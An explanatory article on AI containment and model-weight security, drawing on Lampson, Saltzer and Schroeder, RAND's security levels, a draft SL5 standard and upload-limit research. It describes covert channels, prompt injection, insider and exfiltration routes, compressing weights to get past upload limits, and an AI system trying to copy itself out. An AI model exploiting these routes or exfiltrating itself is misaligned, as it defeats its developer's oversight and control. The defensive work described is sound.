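# Containing AI Systems and Limiting Copies of Their Weights and Data

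## What it means to contain an AI system and limit copies

Containment, in AI security, means restricting what an AI system can read, change and contact. For example, a hospital that uses an AI system to summarise patients' letters wants it to open only those letters and send the summaries only to the ward. Limiting copies means preventing anyone from copying the sensitive data, or the AI system itself, off the computers that hold them. Engineers use largely the same tools for both. Much of the thinking behind these tools dates from the 1970s, when strangers routinely shared one large computer and had reason to distrust each other's programs.

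### Weights, tokens and bytes

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers until the model performs well, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference, and the machines that do this for users are called inference servers. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives a rate of about four tokens for every three words.

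Computers store all of this as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and eight bits make a byte. An English letter takes one byte, so a 750-word answer (about 1,000 tokens) takes roughly 4,500 bytes. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, or two trillion bytes, as much as about 440 million such answers. RAND also puts the size of the most advanced models in the terabytes, and says their size helps defenders because a very large file is harder to copy unnoticed.

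A model's weights are worth stealing because a thief can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. These figures are from 2024.

### What the system reads, what it sends, what others copy

Controls act on three flows of data: into an AI system, out of it, and out of the server that stores its weights. A coding agent, for example, is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine. It reads the project's files, and without controls it could also read the programmer's mail and passwords. It sends out web requests, messages, and finished code. Its weights are stored on a server elsewhere, and other people may try to copy them.

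The usual way to control what an agent can read is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent runs without direct access to other systems. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends that a sandbox give each component of an agent a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no credentials unless somebody grants them explicitly. A sandbox protects only against actions that pass through it. For example, IronClaw, one of the agent systems the paper describes, runs the tools it calls directly inside a closed environment that exposes only the agent's workspace, but tools it reaches through an MCP server (a separate program that offers tools to agents over a standard protocol) run outside that environment.

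Sending data is harder to restrict, because an agent with no outside connections is often useless. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agents on Linux computers, notes that coding agents have good reason to contact model providers, software libraries and documentation sites, but the sandbox must still block transfers to an attacker's machine. The standard solution is an allowlist of addresses the agent may contact, with all others blocked by the system.

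An air gap goes further and removes every network connection between the protected system and the outside. It suits an archive or a research machine, but not a model that paying customers expect to reach online at any hour. RAND names this need for availability as a constraint on how far a commercial developer can isolate its weights. RAND's list of attack routes also includes digital access to air-gapped networks, so an air gap does not guarantee security.

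Users need an AI system's answers, but hardly any need its weights, so a developer can limit copying by keeping the weights behind a narrow interface that accepts questions and returns text. The weights still have to be on a working server, which somebody has to administer.

### Who the controls have to stop

Outside thieves range from lone hackers to the intelligence services of large states, and RAND ranks its security levels by which of these attackers a developer could withstand. Insiders already have some access to the developer's buildings and systems. Outsiders can also recruit or coerce insiders, or plant their own, and RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in the hiring process. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many things, particularly what the best-resourced states can do, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant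 source of risk.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider with no direct access to an AI system puts instructions in a web page, email or file and waits for the system to read them. The system may follow them as if its user had typed them, which gives the outsider something close to an insider's access. *Sandlock* treats prompt injection as a growing class of failure that comes from untrusted data rather than untrusted programs. A sandbox around a single process does not prevent it, because one legitimate step of the agent's work often needs the same combination of permissions that the attack exploits.

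The remaining party is the AI system itself, which may exceed its permissions even when no attacker is involved. For example, it may pursue its assigned goal in a way that nobody thought to forbid. Vetting staff and locking the server room do not prevent this.

### The confinement problem

Distrusting the program itself is an old idea. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, such as a tax calculator, on confidential data. Ordinary access controls can keep the program away from every file except the customer's accounts, but they can't stop it from passing those accounts, which it has to read, to its author. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can transmit information only to its caller. Lampson wanted a solution that works for any program, including one designed to leak data.

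He sorted the escape routes into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an accomplice can read, such as a shared file. Legitimate channels exist for a proper purpose but carry extra information. Lampson's example is the bill. If the tax program sets its own charge somewhere between $10.00 and $10.99, it has 100 amounts to choose from, and each invoice can carry more than six bits about the customer to the owner who receives a copy. Covert channels are things nobody intended for communication at all. The program computes hard for a second to signal a 1 and idles for a second to signal a 0, and another program on the same computer reads the message by noticing how slowly the machine responds. The signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through reliably so long as the effect on the machine is not zero. (Later authors stretched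 "covert channel" to include storage channels as well.)

Total isolation would solve the problem. Lampson dismissed it as impractical, since a program that may call on nothing else cannot even ask the operating system for a file. His workable rules are looser:

- The confined program must keep no memory between one call and the next.
- Any program it calls must be confined too, unless the customer trusts it.
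- The customer, and never the program, decides what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer works out the bill, for example, as a company does when it issues a purchase order.

Present-day agents fit these rules badly, since many keep notes between sessions and many call unconfined outside tools. The scheme also requires the operating system to block every channel, and Lampson conceded that he saw no rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

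His fallback was to limit how much a covert channel can carry and accept the remaining leak. How well this protects a secret depends on the secret's size. At one bit per second, a twelve-character password would leak in about a minute and a half, while two terabytes of weights would take half a million years.

### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, addresses how much data a program should hold in the first place, while Lampson asked what a program might do with data it already holds. The paper's principle of least privilege gives every program and user only the access the job requires. In its airline example, a reservations clerk can book or cancel a seat for any passenger whose name the clerk can supply, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for the flights the agent handles. The airline withholds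 the list from reservations clerks so that a police request for it has to go to the proper level of management.

The principle mainly limits damage. If a clerk makes a mistake or a thief takes over the clerk's account, the harm is limited to what the clerk's permissions allow, and an investigator has fewer people and programs to examine. The principle does not provide confinement, because the boarding agent needs the list and can still read it aloud to a friend.

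Saltzer and Schroeder also supplied the argument for allowlists, which is that mistakes in them are easier to notice. If someone leaves a necessary address off an allowlist, a user who can't reach it will soon complain, but a dangerous address left off a blocklist may never be noticed because it doesn't disrupt ordinary use.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is not enough for AI agents, because reviewers check permissions one identity at a time while agents combine them. For example, one agent might be able to write to an engineering folder, while a second can read both that folder and the payroll records in finance. Each agent's permissions are sensible on their own, but whoever controls the first agent can leave text in the folder that steers the second, and so gain a path to the payroll records.

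Parisel measures this by representing the company as a tree, with the whole firm at depth 0, departments at depth 1, and so on. The distance between two resources is 2 to the power −(2D + 1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Two ordinary folders in one department are 1/8 apart. The engineering folder and the payroll records have only the whole firm in common, so they start at 1/2, and the highest sensitivity label doubles that to 1. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads or the two can exchange messages, and if the largest distance their relevant permissions span reaches a threshold that the security officer has chosen. An agent's effective reach includes everything that the agents downstream of it may do.

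This is a screening tool, as Parisel acknowledges. An arrow means that influence is possible under the current permissions, not that any data has moved. The result also depends heavily on where the officer sets the threshold. Even so, a review that approves each agent separately can miss what the agents can do together.

### The copy problem

Everything so far concerns data inside a system that its owner controls. Once another party receives the data, the owner loses technical control over it, and the recipient decides how to use it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copy problem. The law or public opinion may punish misuse, but only afterwards.

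In their view, the copy problem "can never truly be solved", and arguably should not be, but people can reduce the harm by combining technical tools with legal and social measures. Their programme for doing this, structured transparency, has five parts, and its most useful technique is to avoid handing over a copy. For example, a researcher who wants the mean weight of newborns in a city does not need the birth records. The hospital can calculate the mean and release only that number, keeping the only copy of the records.

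*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the argument to AI models. A developer that publishes its weights has no technical means of preventing dangerous uses and cannot verify how people use the model. A licence may allow it to sue, but only if it learns of the breach. A developer that offers the model only through an API, an interface that takes questions and returns answers, can set rules and withdraw access. The paper's claim that API access solves the copy problem is too strong. The weights stay with the developer, but users still receive copies of the answers, and a competitor who collects enough of them can train another model on them.

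### Preventing, limiting, detecting and tracing

Defenders can intervene at four points. They can prevent access, so that a thief never reaches the file. They can limit transfer, so that someone who does reach the file can take only a limited amount of data in a given time. They can detect transfer by noticing that data is leaving or has left. Finally, they can put a slightly different hidden mark in each recipient's copy, which lets them trace a leaked copy to the person who leaked it.

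Limiting and detecting copying work best together, because slower copying leaves more time to respond. An alarm that takes two days to reach a human comes too late to stop a copy that takes an hour, but it leaves plenty of time to stop one that takes a month. Detection alone has a poor record. Lampson observed that a program that calculates wrongly leaves wrong answers as evidence, while a program that leaks data generally leaves no sign. RAND reports that most intruders who seek long-term access go undiscovered for years.

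Weights form one large file that a developer can keep in few places and watch. The know-how behind them is harder to contain because it can leak in ways that a cap on outgoing data won't catch. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes techniques spread across code, documents and people's heads, which can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen.

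Discovering a theft late helps more if the owner can still make the stolen information useless. Saltzer and Schroeder considered systems that record a theft reliably but don't prevent it, and gave the example of a tactical plan. A commander who knows that the enemy has the plan can draw up a different one. Changing a stolen password also makes it useless, because the server checks passwords against a record and the stolen one no longer matches.

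Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own machines without approval from any server. According to RAND, they also need only computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the structure of the weights may itself reveal. The stolen copy keeps working even if the developer changes every password and trains a better model. Encryption helps if the thief didn't also take the key, but the key then needs the same protection as the weights. The theft matters a little less as newer models overtake the stolen one, but the stolen model keeps the abilities that made it dangerous. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

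## Keeping model weights in few places

A developer cannot call stolen weights back, so it has to stop people from copying them. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, which numbers its security levels from SL1, the weakest, to SL5. The report recommends keeping the weights in a few closely watched places that few people and programs can reach.

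### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to its report's conclusion). Fourteen held senior posts at companies that build the most capable models, including eight in information security. The rest were government security specialists, security professionals from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

The paper lists 38 attack vectors, or ways someone could access or steal the weights, compiled with experts' help. A vector was included if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that remain secret.

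The list has nine categories. Seven routes involve physical access, from a planted device to an armed break-in. Five work through people, and five exploit the AI system itself, for example by asking a model so many questions that its answers reveal something about its weights. There are four routes each for running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, and undermining the system that checks credentials. There are three each for bypassing the main security system, reaching data or networks by unusual means (such as picking up the radio signals that a computer leaks), and attacking through suppliers.

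The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The score reflected how likely a single operation using that route was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND placed the countermeasure for a route in the security level meant for the weakest class for which the route scored above 1. Eight routes scored 1 for all but the two strongest classes, so a company that has worried only about criminals may never have considered them.

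The scores are rounded impressions and are least reliable for the states that the experts disagreed about. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. Counting known cases would not have been better, since many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Expert judgement is probably the best evidence available, but it is weak evidence for the upper levels.

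### The five security levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. For each level, the table shows the attacker it is meant to stop and its main rule for the weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main rule for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Encrypt the weights, log access, and admit only the staff groups that need them |
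| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keep the weights on servers, never on laptops, and control stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Store the weights in a few central places, behind software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolate the storage and build the critical limits into hardware |
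| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND includes them in SL3 alongside criminal gangs, because the two cost about the same to defend against.

The upper levels also require more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The extra layers guard against attackers who have zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. An attacker with two zero-days may get through one layer and be stopped by the next, but one with fifty can probably get through several. An earlier study by the same organisation found that a typical zero-day stays hidden for five years after its discovery.

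RAND offers the levels as a guide for security teams and says that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. RAND developed them through rounds of consultation, not trials at working companies. A developer that adopts every SL3 measure has therefore done what experts recommend against criminal gangs, but has not shown that the measures would stop them.

### Where the copies come from

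One of the 38 routes is a poorly guarded extra copy, such as a backup, a research team's local copy, or a checkpoint (a snapshot of the weights saved during training) that someone forgot to delete. In two examples RAND gives from outside AI, thieves took data without having to break into the main database. Attackers took Uber's user data from database backups in a less secure environment that the company didn't use for its live service. Another thief stole a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs that held personal records of 17.5 million people.

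Copies of a model add up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer trains one model, studies it and sells access to it.

| Stage | What happens | Copies in storage | Copies in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The training machines hold the weights while they adjust them | 0 | 1 |
| Checkpoints | The developer keeps ten snapshots in case a run crashes | 10 | 0 |
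| Backup | A second site keeps the latest three snapshots | 3 | 0 |
| Research | Three teams take a copy each, and an engineer makes one more for a weekend test and forgets it | 4 | 0 |
| Serving | Three data centres store one copy each and load it into 20 groups of servers | 3 | 60 |
| Total | | 20 | 61 |

That makes 81 copies. The earliest checkpoints would be worth little to a thief, but the last few are nearly as good as the finished model.

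Now suppose the developer deletes all but two checkpoints, keeps one backup, and has the three research teams share a single copy. Including the three copies at the data centres, seven of the twenty stored copies remain. All 60 copies in the memory of the inference servers also remain, because their number depends on how many customers the developer has. Centralising therefore mostly removes copies that nobody was using or watching, and the developer has to protect the working copies in some other way.

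### Fewer copies, and approval for each new one

At SL2 a researcher may still copy the weights to another server if the copy gets the same encryption, access controls and logging as the original. The developer either blocks copies that break this rule or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3 employees can no longer make copies for themselves. Anyone who needs a full copy, for example for a new data centre, must get approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval sets the number of copies in advance. The machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys must not run less secure programs, and the developer must not share those machines with other companies.

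These rules prevent attackers from stealing weights through forgotten copies. They also give the security team fewer servers to configure and update, and so fewer chances to make a mistake. But they don't stop an attacker who gets into one of the remaining servers, and a few central stores are an obvious target for a determined thief.

### Fewer people and programs

RAND's SL3 allows at most 20 people to copy the weights. Up to 50 may work on them directly, on computers cut off from every network, and up to 100 may run their own code on them, with a limit on output. Permissions expire unless renewed, outside services get no access, and at least two people must approve any change to security-relevant code. Code that reads the weights should be simple and rely on as little outside software as possible.

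Each person removed from the list of those who can access the weights leaves an attacker with one fewer person to deceive, bribe or threaten, and one fewer password to steal. A shorter list doesn't protect against attacks that need no employee, such as exploiting a flaw in the server's software or tampering with a component before delivery.

It can also miss people whose access is easy to overlook. Several experts described "break glass" permissions, which let someone in operations or the legal department open everything in an emergency. These people sometimes know less about security than the engineers do, and their keys bypass most of the other defences. At SL5 the developer may have no such recovery route, so weights would presumably be lost if their key went missing.

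One of the sharpest disagreements among the experts was over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought a cut of that size unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND addresses this by making access less dangerous. A researcher who can use the weights but cannot copy them is a much smaller risk.

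### Interfaces that make copying hard

At SL3, even authorised staff may not open the weights as a file. They use the weights through software that the security team has checked, and the software differs by task. Customers send and receive text. Researchers who fine-tune a model (train it further) can pass data forward through it and corrections back without seeing the weights.

The check has to cover what a function would reveal after many uses. For example, even a function that returns only one weight per request would let a user copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. RAND also warns against letting users choose freely how the software scores the model's errors, because an engineer could work out the weights from those scores. Researchers who need complete freedom can work in a room where the computers have no outside connections and guards make sure nobody brings storage devices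 in or takes them out.

Letting researchers use the model only through an interface prevents the simplest theft, in which someone with permission opens the weights file and copies it. It works equally well against an outsider who has stolen a researcher's password, because the password gives access only to the interface. It does not protect against flaws in the interface's code, physical attacks on the machine, or whatever a patient user can learn from the model's answers.

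Many existing tools and workflows fail the test because they need full access to the weights. They include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Developers would have to rebuild these tools or move the work into the isolated room.

### Guarding against insiders

The people who remain on the list also need monitoring. At SL3, the developer runs background checks on all employees and rescreens those with access to the weights every six months. It monitors what they do with the weights and tells them so, because knowing this may deter them. It also gives colleagues an easy way to report concerns. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports having a reporting scheme,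 but it also suggests that in most cases nobody noticed anything.

Screening for people with a motive to betray their employer can miss employees who do so unknowingly. A foreign agent can pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or as an opponent of fast AI development to one who shares that worry. Candidates whom a state has trained for years before they apply are even harder to spot. Much of the damage insiders do is accidental, and a restrictive interface helps prevent that more than a background check does.

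None of this helps if the company's leaders themselves grant access to the weights, either for money or because an investor can pressure them. At SL4 the developer also has to vet its investors.

### Whether any company can resist a state

The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In 2024, RAND held that no developer could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

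The pessimists have a good deal of evidence. Intruders and leakers have taken secrets from US intelligence agencies, which have more practice at keeping secrets than any AI company. Isolating a network also gives imperfect protection. One expert said that testing classified networks for leaks turns up about 300 unintended contacts with the outside each year. Estimates of what attacks cost are misleading too, because a state that has already built its tools can use them on another target for far less than they cost to develop.

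The best argument on the other side is that weights are an unusual kind of secret. They are too large to memorise and hardly anyone needs to read them, whereas an intelligence report is useless until somebody reads it. A developer can therefore restrict weights in ways that would stop an intelligence agency from functioning if applied to its reports.

Experience is unlikely to settle the disagreement soon, because a successful theft can stay hidden for years and outsiders can't distinguish a state that never tried from one that tried and failed. The disagreement matters less for standard operations, the level below. States rarely run top-priority operations, while RAND says the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard ones a year. A company that couldn't stop a top-priority operation could still stop most standard ones.

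### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a company would have to build to reach SL5, the top security level. It is a draft, dated March 2026, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. In May 2025, Thiergart's talk *Security* described a group of around 40 people that aimed to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026, the technical side alone had 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The target had become 2028 or 2029, with developers able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

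The draft, version 0.1, covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is an overlay that adds requirements to 43 controls, in ten families, from an existing catalogue of security controls by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

Thiergart and colleagues describe Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network that each sit within a single building. Only systems that need direct access to the weights run inside an enclave. Every program there must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, including one from the most heavily vetted group of staff. A larger network for other research surrounds the enclaves. It has no connection to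 the outside world and may link several sites through encrypted lines. Each line needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, double doors that admit one person at a time, and shielding that keeps radio signals from leaking out. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

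These rules make sense mainly for the kind of company Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, a developer that is close to automating AI research and earns more by using its best model for internal research than by serving customers with it. Such a developer can afford to keep the model off the internet, unlike one that depends on subscriptions.

The draft's protections also cover the research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, as well as the data that goes into the model and comes out of it. The draft treats an AI system that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures aimed specifically at such attempts.

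### What it would cost in research speed

Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside the enclaves. Researchers there must submit each program for testing and signing before it runs, so they cannot type a line, look at the result and try another. This most affects people who fine-tune models or study their internals, because that work requires the weights. Other researchers are less affected because the wider network allows quick experiments with unreviewed code, including code written by AI models, as long as it runs on confined machines with few privileges.

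Training across several sites may become impossible, because machines that train one model together have to exchange large updates and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything above the data cap must travel on encrypted drives. The draft speculates that some forms of training could work with one such delivery a day. It leaves open a different rule if someone can show that long-distance lines can withstand attack by a state, and lists this among its main open questions.

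Data from outside must wait in a separate area while software, and sometimes a person, checks it for content designed to corrupt a model. According to the draft, even the best detection available is inadequate against sophisticated attackers, so researchers would face the delay without getting full protection. The draft gives no estimate of how much SL5 would slow research, which makes it hard to judge whether a company racing its competitors would switch to it.

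### How far developers have gone

Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, for contributions. They note that being listed does not imply endorsement, and their draft names no company that has adopted it.

In any case, a developer that runs its best models on present chips cannot fully comply with the draft, however well it guards its buildings. The draft requires the AI accelerator, the chip that does the model's calculations, to control who can read its memory without relying on the rest of the computer. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs do not account for physical attacks on the chip. Manufacturers must design these features in before production begins, so whether chips made in 2028 have them depends on what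 developers ask for years earlier.

Staff vetting is the other large gap. A private company cannot investigate applicants the way a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. They would also have the company's own security chief certify its facilities, and they ask whether that provides meaningful assurance.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's (2026) programme for a July workshop included talks on the SL5 overlay and on a standard for SL3. NIST has since published a first draft of its own analysis and recommendations for AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends overlays on proven standards until one written for AI exists. It adds that, at any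 security level, monitoring tools that work in an ordinary office network may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre, and that shutting machines down to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time.

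## Upload limits on the servers that hold the weights

Even when a developer keeps the weights in few places, the inference servers hold complete copies in memory and have to stay connected to customers. The developer can make these servers hard to break into, but it also needs a defence that can still work if someone takes one over completely. One such defence is an upload limit, which caps how much data may leave the servers in a given time. It relies on the weights being far larger than the short text answers that users receive.

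### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worked out the idea of upload limits in detail in 2024, though he thought the basic proposal was already well known. Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) illustrates it with a single cable that can carry at most 100 GB a day out of the machine that runs the model. Someone who controls that machine can't exceed the limit, however they broke in.

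The limit is also simple to check. Rinberg estimates that enforcing it takes fewer than 200 lines of code, or none if the cable itself is slow enough, which leaves little room for programming errors.

The upload limit can't be lower than what customers need, so Greenblatt asked how much text a developer's best model would generate compared with its number of weights. He reasoned that a company generating vastly more text than it had trained the model on would have done better to spend more on training. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per weight, so he concluded that the model might generate roughly as many tokens as it has weights. This estimate is loose, and he allowed for generated text of up to a hundred times the training text, or 2,000 tokens per weight.

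Greenblatt gave the example of a future GPT-6 that takes up 100 TB and writes a short book for every person on earth. Eight billion books of 100,000 tokens make 800 trillion tokens, which would fit into 10 TB if compression brought each token down to a tenth of a bit. An intruder who replaced every book with stolen data would have a tenth of the model. Greenblatt called the tenth of a bit optimistic. An early test with small models got below one bit per token, but getting below a tenth seemed unlikely without further measures. The size of the model matters just as much as the compression. If the model took up 1 TB, the same traffic would be enough for ten complete copies.

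Greenblatt guessed that there was about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could, fairly cheaply, stop attackers from taking the weights unless they defeated the data centre's physical security. He thought it about 60 percent likely that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful layer of defence even without such a guarantee. He said he was not a security expert and had spent 30 to 50 hours on the subject.

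He later became less hopeful because developers, particularly OpenAI, had begun to release smaller models that do more computation for each answer. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion weights, which would take up 200 GB at two bytes each. The problem is partly offset because such models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users don't need to receive the reasoning.

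Even if upload limits stop an intruder from stealing the weights, the intruder can still run the model on the developer's own machines and get answers that nobody monitors. Greenblatt thought this could cause huge problems but was probably much less bad than losing the weights, and that the developer might eventually detect it. Upload limits give the least protection to a developer's cheaper models, because those models are smaller and serve more traffic.

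### How long a theft would take

The exfiltration time is how long an attacker would need to send out a complete copy of the weights under a given limit:

exfiltration time = size of the weights as sent ÷ (daily upload limit × share of the limit the attacker can use unnoticed)

In Rinberg's example, the model takes up 1 TB and the developer sends its customers 1 TB of text a day, so the upload limit has to be at least 1 TB a day. An attacker who could use the whole limit would need one day to upload the weights. The table shows how the result changes with different values.

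| Case | Size as sent | Daily limit | Attacker's share | Exfiltration time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 TB | 1 TB | 100% | 1 day |
| Larger model | 5 TB | 1 TB | 100% | 5 days |
| Smaller model | 0.2 TB | 1 TB | 100% | About 5 hours |
| Lower limit | 1 TB | 0.1 TB | 100% | 10 days |
| Attacker has to avoid notice | 1 TB | 1 TB | 10% | 10 days |
| Lower limit, and attacker has to avoid notice | 1 TB | 0.1 TB | 10% | 100 days |

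Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could compress weights considerably before sending them, so an upload limit needs to be well below the weights' stored size.

The figure of 1 TB of text a day is a guess and is probably too low. Rinberg started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models and that handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. The estimate counts two bytes per token, which is roughly enough to store the token's number in the model's vocabulary but less than its letters would take. It then treats half of the tokens as output and assumes that OpenAI produces four times as much. A trillion tokens at two bytes each is 2 TB, but the post gives 500 GB. Correcting this error raises the estimate to 4 TB a day and reduces the exfiltration time to six hours.

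A reader who replied to the post used figures for Google and other companies to estimate 1 to 10 TB of text per data centre per day, and 1 to 10 TB for the weights. Rinberg largely agreed. Given those ranges, exfiltration could take anywhere from 2.4 hours to ten days, so only a developer with its own traffic figures can do the calculation properly.

The attacker's share of the traffic is the hardest term to estimate. Another reader suggested that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and Rinberg agreed that an attacker was unlikely to get all of the traffic. But traffic varies, so the limit has to be higher than an average day's traffic, and an attacker can use the spare capacity without taking any from customers. If a service sends 1 TB on an ordinary day under a daily limit of 1.5 TB, an attacker could use the remaining 0.5 TB to copy out a 1 TB model in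 two days. One remedy is to allow short bursts but hold the day's total to a fixed cap. An attacker might also hide data inside ordinary answers, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) derives bounds on how much could leave that way.

The delay that upload limits need to impose depends on how fast the developer can respond to a theft. Rinberg argues that a theft taking two years would hardly matter, because newer models will be meaningfully different by then. Upload limits are meant to stretch a theft from minutes to days or weeks, and monitoring has to catch it in that time. The limit must cover all the servers together, because an attacker who controlled thousands of them could otherwise take a small piece of the model from each.

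### Sending the answers in fewer bits

A developer can lower the upload limit without turning customers away if it compresses answers before sending them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to do this.

The safest way to compress the text preserves every word. The secure server and a machine outside it both run the same small public model, which gives a probability to every possible next token. A token with probability p then takes about −log₂ p bits to send, so better predictions mean fewer bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Without any prediction, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. The machine outside makes the same predictions, so it can turn the bits back into exactly the same text.

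A public Mistral model with seven billion weights compressed text from a large collection of real chatbot conversations to 0.18 of its original size, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary compression program gzip. Rinberg and colleagues then trained ten adapters, small add-on files that each specialise the model in one kind of conversation, such as business or role play. The ratio fell to 0.09 with the right adapter and 0.13 with a wrong one. In practice, software has to choose the adapter from the user's question. It chose correctly only 55 percent of the time, but the ratio was still 0.10.

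Compressing the 1 TB of daily text to 0.18 of its size lets the limit fall to 180 GB a day, at which a 1 TB model takes 5.6 days to exfiltrate. At 0.09, it takes 11 days. That is a real gain for a method that changes nothing the customer sees, but it falls well short of Greenblatt's illustration, because a ratio of 0.09 still means more than one bit per token, over ten times the tenth of a bit he hoped for.

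The developer can save more if it lets the wording change. Rinberg and colleagues had the large model solve competition maths problems and short programming tasks, then asked it to rewrite each solution as briefly as possible without losing the answer. On the maths problems, the original solutions compressed to 0.073 and the rewritten ones to 0.039. When the model wrote ten versions and the developer kept the one that compressed best, the figure fell to 0.034. Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

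A ratio of about 0.03 gives an exfiltration time of 33 days. Rinberg's post gives 20 days because it doubles a rounded figure of ten days. But these solutions were full of predictable phrases and had a definite answer to preserve. Nobody has shown that the same treatment would work on a letter of condolence or a legal explanation, and a user who wanted the longer explanation would lose it.

### Ten bits instead of an answer

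In the most extreme method that Rinberg and colleagues tried, the large model sends only ten yes/no answers out of the secure servers. A small model outside, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, first answers the user's question. It then writes ten yes/no questions about its solution, for example whether it applied a tax only to the right items. The larger Claude Opus, inside, answers them in one bit each, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the secure server can run an identical copy of Haiku to generate them too. For a typical competition maths problem, this method sends ten bits instead of about 18,000.

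The tests that matter most used problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus could solve. After Opus answered Haiku's ten questions, Haiku solved between 23 and 72 percent of the problems in easier sets and between 7 and 38 percent in harder ones, although the 72 percent comes from a set of only 12 problems. Rinberg and colleagues also let Haiku answer its own questions, with no information from Opus. Haiku then solved 19 percent of the school maths problems, compared with 23 percent when Opus answered, and 36 percent of the programming tasks, compared with 38. On competition maths it did better without Opus, solving 11 percent instead of 7. Much of the improvement therefore came from making Haiku check its work.

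Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered the questions. A deployed model would have to rely on its own answer, which is sometimes wrong and could mislead the small model.

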